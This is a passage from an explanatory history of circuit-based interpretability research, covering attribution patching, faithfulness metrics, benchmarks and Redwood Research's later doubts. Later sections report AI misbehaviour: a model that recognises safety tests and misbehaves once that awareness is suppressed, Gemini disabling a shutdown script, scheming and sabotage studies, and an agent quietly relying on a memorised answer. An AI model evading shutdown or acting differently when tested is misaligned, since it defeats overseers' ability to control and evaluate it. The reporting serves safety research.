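Testing every connection separately becomes impractical in large models. Neel Nanda had proposed a shortcut, attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a derivative. If e is the value passing along a connection and L is the score, then

change in L ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

with the derivative taken on the clean prompt. One run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that also supplies derivatives during training, give estimates for all connections at once.

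In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) ranked connections by the size of this estimate and kept the top ones. Their method, edge attribution patching, matched the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, and better on average. Its estimates were nevertheless poor. On the Python task, they correlated only weakly with the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large. The method uses only the derivative at the clean value, so the estimate goes wrong if the effect levels off as the value moves toward the corrupted one. The method also cannot use KL divergence, ACDC's most reliable measure, because the divergence is at its minimum in the unaltered model, so every derivative there is zero. Syed and colleagues recommend using their method to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the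 rest.

Hanna and colleagues later improved the estimates by averaging the derivative over several points between the two inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) presents this as the next step after activation patching and then attribution patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes another way to reduce the errors, a second-order correction that allows for changes in the derivative. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, still present ACDC as a tool for identifying circuits systematically.

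Researchers also changed what circuits were made of. An attention head can do several unrelated jobs, so a list of heads may explain little. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) instead built circuits from features found by sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as "plural noun". Because there were so many features to test, they estimated each one's effect using attribution patching and integrated gradients.

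Their main task was subject–verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". In Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 100 features explained most of the performance, while explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 features and 50,000 neurons. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features. The circuits include error terms for whatever the autoencoders fail to capture, and removing the most important of these badly hurt performance. The researchers also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early layers respond to particular words, and these differed between the sentences used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

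Marks and colleagues also used their circuits to edit a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses on data where gender always matched profession, then removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession. Their work adapts Redwood's methods. They mean-ablate everything outside the circuit, as the IOI team did, but they use "completeness" to mean how much of the task the model can still do after the circuit is removed.

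### How far the scores depend on the test

Conmy's team had found that the choice of ablation changes which circuit a search returns. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that it also changes the verdict on a fixed circuit. They took the IOI circuit, to which its discoverers had given a faithfulness of 87%, and varied the test:

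- The IOI team had described connections between heads at particular word positions, but had tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead, at the specified positions, gave a median well over 100%.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every word position lowered them further. Some combinations produced scores below 0%.
- Scores rose with the number of ABC sentences used to calculate the mean, and they were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.
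- Averaging the percentages for individual sentences gave a much higher figure than taking the percentage of the averages, as the IOI team had done.

The circuit also matched the model far better on average than on individual sentences, where a few outliers scored in the tens of thousands of percent. High and low scores partly cancelled in the average, much as errors can cancel in causal scrubbing.

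Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps to define the task, and they do not conclude that one ablation is correct. Mean ablation over ABC sentences preserves everything those sentences share, including any information the model uses to predict that a name comes next, so it tests whether a circuit can choose between names. Zero ablation removes that shared information too, so a circuit passes only if it can also predict that a name comes next.

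They demonstrated the point on a tiny model compiled from a known program, which calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling the connection changes nothing and makes it seem unnecessary, whereas zeroing it removes the position information. Conmy and colleagues had counted this connection as part of the true circuit while searching with resampling, and ACDC had scored badly. When the true circuit was defined to match the ablation used in the search, ACDC and both of its rivals recovered it perfectly.

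Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced single scores with statistical tests, the first three of which are demanding. The *equivalence* test requires the circuit and the model to each outscore the other on about half the prompts. The *independence* test requires the scores of what remains after removing the circuit to be unrelated to the model's scores. The *minimality* test requires removing each connection in the circuit to matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

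Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a toy model passed independence and minimality, and the Python circuit passed minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, or about 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness. Some of these surplus connections may have come from the ACDC team's conversion of head classes into connections, since Shi and colleagues used that team's version of the circuits.

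The IOI circuit fell short of an ideal standard, but in a more lenient test it was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Together, the tests support the claim that Redwood found parts of the model that matter greatly for the task, but not the stronger claim that it found all of them and nothing else.

### Known circuits and a shared benchmark

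Researchers can avoid relying on unreliable reference circuits by training models whose circuits are known in advance. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 such models for *InterpBench*, 85 based on small programs and one based on a simplified IOI circuit with a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover head. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and penalised the model when swapping a part of the intended circuit did not have the effect predicted by the program, or when swapping any other part changed the output. The resulting weights resemble those of ordinary trained models much more than compiled weights do.

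On 16 of the models, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, an older method that learns which components to switch off. Integrated gradients came close to ACDC, while plain edge attribution patching did poorly. This reverses the result of Syed and colleagues, who had scored methods against circuits that people identified by hand. Known circuits provide better evidence about accuracy, but each of these models performs only one task, and their training discourages the redundancy that made IOI difficult.

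*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), combines a known circuit with natural models and public leaderboards. Its main tasks are IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has easy and hard sets of school science questions. The natural models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each tested only on tasks that suit it. A private test set for IOI uses names and objects that are not in the public data.

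One track of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference, C the circuit, N the whole network and ∅ the network with everything ablated. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had used faithfulness for two different purposes, and they give each its own measure. Both use the proportion of connections kept, k, at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100%:

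- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR)** is the area under f as k goes from 0 to 1. Higher is better, so it rewards finding the parts that help with the task.
- **Circuit–model distance (CMD)** is the area between f and 1. Zero is best, so it rewards finding everything that affects the task, including parts that do harm.

A circuit that leaves out negative heads might have f = 1.2. This raises its CPR but adds 0.2 to its distance from the model, so the two scores together show the ambiguity that favoured the "naive" IOI circuit, which a single score hid. Using many circuit sizes also avoids having to pick a threshold.

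The table gives some of the results. The first column shows how well each method recovered the connections of a trained model with a known IOI circuit (higher is better). The other columns show CMD (lower is better).

| Method | Known IOI circuit | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | ARC hard, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
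| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| The same, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| The same, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues judge integrated gradients over inputs to be the best method overall. Their comparison does not include ACDC. The most similar method they tested, exact patching, was best for IOI in GPT-2 small but did poorly elsewhere, and it was too slow for the larger models. They suggest that it did poorly because it had too few examples, or because the effects of single connections do not predict the effect of removing many at once. In a wider comparison on GPT-2 small, five of the six non-random methods based on connections or masks would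 be hard to tell apart, so a good result on the original IOI task is weak evidence for a new method.

The other track compares methods for finding where a model stores a particular concept, such as the position of the right answer in a list. Distributed alignment search, which uses a proposed algorithm to learn the relevant directions, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. This weakens the case for treating such features as a model's natural units, but it does not contradict the work of Marks and colleagues on feature circuits, which measured how few parts could account for a behaviour.

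MIB keeps much of Redwood's work, including the IOI task, GPT-2 small and the logit difference. Its concept track also looks for the two signals that the IOI team had separated, the position and the identity of the repeated name, in the heads that the team identified. MIB replaces mean ablation with values from specified alternative prompts, assesses minimality as part of its measurement across circuit sizes, and has no equivalent of the original completeness test.

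### When a language model already has the answer

A private test set guards against methods that fit particular prompts, but not against a system that has been exposed to the IOI paper. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 that receives the heads and MLPs in a circuit, runs its own experiments and explains what each part does. Haklay and colleagues compared its explanations with published ones for six circuits, and the agent seemed competitive with human experts.

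The researchers then asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results. It correctly listed the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the four induction heads and both previous token heads. Its only error was adding two heads to the duplicate token class. Signs that Claude already knew the circuit were easy to miss in the agent's normal work, because it did not mention recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's vocabulary, and still got some heads wrong.

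To test whether Claude's accuracy depended on the experimental results, the researchers mixed those results with shuffled data. Accuracy on IOI fell substantially once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone cannot explain it. With less noise, accuracy barely changed, which could mean either that Claude was drawing on memory or that the real pattern was still visible.

IOI remains a usable, if imperfect, test for ACDC and attribution patching because they calculate their rankings from activations. An agent built on a language model could instead recall the IOI paper, so correctly explaining the circuit's 26 heads is no longer good evidence that it can analyse a circuit. Changing the names in the prompts does not help, because the heads and their roles stay the same.

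Haklay and colleagues propose a way to check a grouping of heads without comparing it to a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings of the IOI heads scored −0.28, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and Redwood's original classes scored 0.21.

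## The researchers who moved on, and how the work has been judged

Redwood also tried to teach its methods to a larger group. In *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) invited people to Berkeley that winter to work out how small language models produce particular behaviours. REMIX was a paid programme of about a month. Redwood expected to take 30 to 50 people, who did not need experience in interpretability. After a week of training, they would investigate behaviours under the direction of Redwood's staff and test their explanations by causal scrubbing.

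Redwood Research argued that causal scrubbing made a programme as large as REMIX practical. Researchers had previously lacked an agreed standard of evidence for judging explanations from dozens of newcomers, and an automatic test could reject many of the wrong ones. Redwood also hoped to hire some participants and to practise running a big collaboration. ACDC, which drew on REMIX's support, is the best-known result. Critics who had talked to people around Redwood reported that many other projects failed because participants had too little research mentorship.

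### Where three researchers took the methods

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a broad review of the field published in January 2025, had three former Redwood researchers among its co-authors. Arthur Conmy was by then at Google DeepMind, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso at FAR AI, another AI safety research organisation. Joseph Miller and Bilal Chughtai, who had shown how much faithfulness scores depend on the type of ablation, were also co-authors. Redwood's alumni clearly had standing in the field, but their later work is better evidence of whether they kept using Redwood's methods.

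Garriga-Alonso stayed closest to Redwood's approach. Besides InterpBench, FAR AI's page *Adrià Garriga-Alonso* lists two 2024 studies that build directly on IOI. One tested the IOI, Greater-Than and Python documentation circuits on inputs chosen to make them fail, and found that the IOI and Python circuits behaved differently from the full model even on harmless inputs. The other partly worked out how Mamba, a non-transformer language model, performs the IOI task.

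He then turned to a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network holds an internal plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead, and at the start of a level it sometimes walks in circles to gain time for computation. According to MATS's *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, a page from a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, his team identified by hand the directions that represent simple concepts. Changing these affected the network's behaviour much more than changing directions found with sparse autoencoders or probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations). The IOI team had also relied on close inspection and intervention, though on a very different network. He has since left FAR AI and, according to the MATS page, works independently on "self-alignment" with open-source models and on reproducible inference.

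Conmy moved further away from circuits. His 2023 work was still about them, and included ACDC, attribution patching and research on copy suppression. From 2024, most of the publications he lists are about sparse autoencoders, including Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. A 2025 paper combined the two lines of work by building circuits from autoencoder features to study how models learn from examples in a prompt. Later papers are about the written reasoning of AI models, or report that simple baselines compete well with more elaborate methods.

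His most direct contribution to safety in a deployed product was his work on probes. MATS's *Arthur Conmy* names him as one of the core engineers who first added them to deployments of Gemini, Google's main AI model. This work does not depend on circuits, because training a probe requires labelled examples but no account of how the model computes anything. In a Cambridge lecture, Conmy (2026) presented automated circuit discovery as early work and discussed when other approaches suit the problem better. He later worked on Gemini's post-training, and MATS's *Arthur Conmy* now lists him at Anthropic.

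Goldowsky-Dill had helped develop both causal scrubbing and general path patching. At Apollo in 2024, he was still trying to break networks into meaningful parts, but he looked for features that interact sparsely instead of tracing paths between attention heads. By 2025, the posts he lists were about detecting strategic deception with linear probes and whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 can tell when someone is testing it. He and Jérémy Scheurer, who had led the study of causal scrubbing's pitfalls, also contributed to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Balesni, Schoen and colleagues, 2025), which deals with covert behaviour such as lying and sabotage. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the organisation's agenda as a "Science of Scheming", the study of whether and how future systems will come to scheme.

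Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote ACDC but was not on Redwood's staff, so his career is weaker evidence of Redwood's influence. According to FAR AI's page *Stefan Heimersheim*, he worked at Apollo on splitting up a network's parameters and on detecting deception, then at FAR AI until February 2026, and then moved to Google DeepMind.

### Redwood's verdict on its own work

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who had led much of the research, looked back on it in a podcast from Redwood Research. Shlegeris thinks the IOI paper helped the field, if only by showing that models can be messier than researchers would like. He had encouraged the team to find "the biggest circuit ever". (He credits the paper to Rowan Wang, evidently the Kevin Wang named on it.)

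Causal scrubbing did more to change their minds. When Redwood applied it to explanations researchers had already accepted, the scores were unimpressive, and Shlegeris says this "kind of shook us a little". Greenblatt felt the literature had implied a deeper understanding than anyone had, though he says Redwood may have read it carelessly. These scores are so hard to interpret that on their own they were weak grounds for pessimism.

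Greenblatt's second reason came from research that Redwood never published. He wanted to know how models with two to four layers predict whether the next word should be "is" or "was". Circuit researchers often choose behaviours that look easy to explain, but Greenblatt chose this one because it accounts for a relatively large share of a small model's loss. Anything that helps a model predict the right word could play a part in the behaviour.

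He rewrote the model's calculation as a sum of terms. First-order terms capture what individual words contribute to the prediction, and second- and third-order terms adjust the total. He read a lot of web text to try to work out what each term did. He found many small heuristics, including some in which capitalisation changed how much attention a word received. There was no simple way to write them all down, and the only way he knew to reproduce the model's statistics was to train another model.

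Greenblatt concluded that interpretability researchers often mistake part of an explanation for the whole. An experiment may correctly show that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour when many others also contribute and one of them matters more. He wants researchers to report what fraction of the effect their mechanism explains, which path patching's "proportion explained" is meant to measure.

Other researchers cannot check the "is" and "was" result, and Greenblatt acknowledges that it has limits. He made the most progress on custom models designed to be easier to decompose, the calculations took a lot of computing power, and he is not sure he broke the model down at the right level. He suspects larger models are mostly no easier to decompose, but he did not test this.

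In Redwood's announcement of REMIX, Shlegeris had already written that tasks like IOI were probably exceptions. He called studying them "streetlight interpretability", after the person who searches for lost keys only where the light is good. Redwood also described mechanistic interpretability in the announcement as one of the most promising ways to help prevent an AI takeover. It was therefore recruiting dozens of people to a project whose main weakness it had already identified, hoping that the easier cases would still teach it something.

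That hope faded in about December 2022. During a week's break in REMIX, Shlegeris questioned whether the field deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and became steadily more sceptical. When he and Greenblatt went through possible uses of a model's internals, they tended to find that each had an easier first step that did not require a human-readable explanation. In early 2023 Redwood looked for problems on which access to the internals would beat the best simple alternative, but Shlegeris now thinks the settings it chose were too strange and abstract. Redwood later left the field for other safety research.

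Shlegeris and Greenblatt have different regrets about how Redwood did the work. Shlegeris wishes it had behaved more like biologists with the first microscope, who look at many things and report what they see. Greenblatt thinks it spent too long developing methods and too little time using them to answer questions. They agree that Redwood should not have done the work at all. Shlegeris would rather have spent the time thinking about how quickly AI might advance and what a safety plan should contain. This judgement is about the best use of Redwood's time, and the work could still have been useful to others. Shlegeris still thinks interpretability research is worthwhile, though for different reasons than he did in 2021.

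### Outside critics in 2023

In 2023, a group of anonymous critics found Redwood's output underwhelming for the $21 million or so it had received, a third of which went to running a shared office. The critics were impressed by the IOI paper but thought it no better than two other recent interpretability papers, one mainly by two independent researchers and the other by two PhD students. They also thought Redwood had expanded through REMIX before it had a research agenda it was confident in.

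Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood and co-written the IOI paper, replied that this way of judging research would make any ambitious programme look bad early on, and that when such a project fails, it is easy to say afterwards that the failure was obvious. His main example was Redwood's earlier work on making models reliable, but the point applies to interpretability too. Another commenter objected that the critics had compared Redwood's whole budget with the cost of a few successes picked from elsewhere, leaving out what funders spend on projects that fail. Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, said that Redwood expected to produce most of its value in the future.

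Redwood also told the critics that it considered causal scrubbing more important than the IOI paper. The critics agreed that causal scrubbing was more novel but were unsure whether it would be practical. The limited use of the full algorithm since then supports their doubt.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) challenges the safety case for the whole field, with Redwood's papers among its examples. It accepts that the IOI team worked out a circuit but says this offers no route to detecting deception. The circuit explains why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why the model considers either name. Even after several rounds of refinement, Redwood's explanation of induction in a two-layer model was incomplete and not fully understandable to a person. The essay argues that if such small examples are this hard, reverse-engineering a frontier model looks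 hopeless.

Its deeper objection would apply even if the methods worked perfectly. If researchers could list every feature in a model and found one that detects guns, they still could not tell whether the model is dangerous or just good at recognising guns, because danger depends on how the parts combine and on the situation the model is in. A model that would seize power if it had the chance might have no plan to do so for anyone to find beforehand. The essay concludes that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it, and offers this as a guess at why Redwood stopped. Shlegeris and Greenblatt's later account largely confirms the guess.

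The most forceful reply came from a commenter who argued that people cannot judge basic science by the uses they can already imagine. Nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before understanding what it was, the commenter wrote, and interpretability may be the best available way to learn how neural networks work. Another commenter cited research on a network trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, which builds an internal picture of the board and uses it to choose moves. Existing theories of deep learning had not led people to expect this. A third doubted that interpretability was the most direct route to a general theory, and suggested developing mathematical theories first and using interpretability to find where they fail. These replies defend the field as science, but they do not answer the essay's narrower point, because none of them shows how a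 circuit like IOI would help anyone catch a deceptive model.

### Whether networks have parts worth finding

The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts makes one of the fullest defences of the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and that the difficulty of biology has not put off biologists.

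Shlegeris and Greenblatt draw the opposite lesson from biology. A protein is a useful unit because its parts are physically attached, so they interact far more with one another than with the rest of the cell. Shlegeris sees nothing in a neural network that would keep groups of activations separate like this, so any description above the basic mathematics may lose a lot of detail. Researchers can measure a network far more precisely than a cell, as Potts's argument implies, but that does not guarantee that the network has simple parts. The disagreement is partly empirical. IOI is some evidence for useful parts, since a few classes of heads account for much of the behaviour, but the backup heads and the "is" and "was" study are evidence against them.

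Potts also rejects the claim that interpretability has produced nothing useful. The discovery of induction heads, for example, led to better versions of state space models, a family of alternatives to the transformer. Causal abstraction improved methods for steering language models by changing their internal states. Redwood contributed little directly to either advance.

Potts concedes much more on safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits to detect the problem or find the fix. Potts writes that he still has no success story, and he advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety", though he remains hopeful about the long run. If he had to assess a model's risks today, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing and treat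 interpretability as a long-term investment.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the field's leading teams, announced that it had given up its most ambitious goal, reverse-engineering networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Conmy co-wrote, says that the team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, whether or not they look inside the model.

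The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. For much of 2024 it had judged them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed a model's activations, without knowing what a lower but still substantial error meant in practice. Redwood had had similar trouble interpreting "loss recovered". Google DeepMind learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built from their features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

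Its main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave in safety tests, but it had become very good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This is a closer example of interpretability researchers helping with the safety of a leading model than any Potts could cite. The tests were artificial, and in principle the change could have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, though Google DeepMind does not think so. The best version of the method used a single pair of contrasting prompts and did not require a circuit or a detailed explanation.

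In another case the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction to put first. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The researchers stopped there, because the simplest methods had answered the question.

Much of this resembles Redwood's reasoning. Google DeepMind also believes that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy heuristics, and that researchers have made little progress on the tail. One obstacle it lists is self-repair, which the IOI team had also encountered. It thanks people who made its points earlier, including Shlegeris, Greenblatt, Steinhardt and Lawrence Chan, a co-author of causal scrubbing. This suggests that Redwood influenced the field through its doubts as well as its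 methods. But the list also includes Potts and several Anthropic researchers, so Redwood's share of the influence is hard to measure.

Redwood and Google DeepMind changed course for partly different reasons. Redwood lost confidence when explanations of very small models scored badly and it kept finding easier ways to reach its goals. Google DeepMind says the messy heuristics were not decisive, and it is content to use the clear structure and leave the rest unexplained. It also had an opportunity that Redwood lacked in 2022, because models now show deception, awareness of being tested and other worrying behaviour that researchers can study directly.

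Some commenters feared that the new approach would discourage important discoveries. One asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of their theories before developing them. Google DeepMind accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it. It wants curiosity-driven work to end in a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. It also asks for a stronger justification than usual from anyone who studies a tiny language model such as GPT-2 small.
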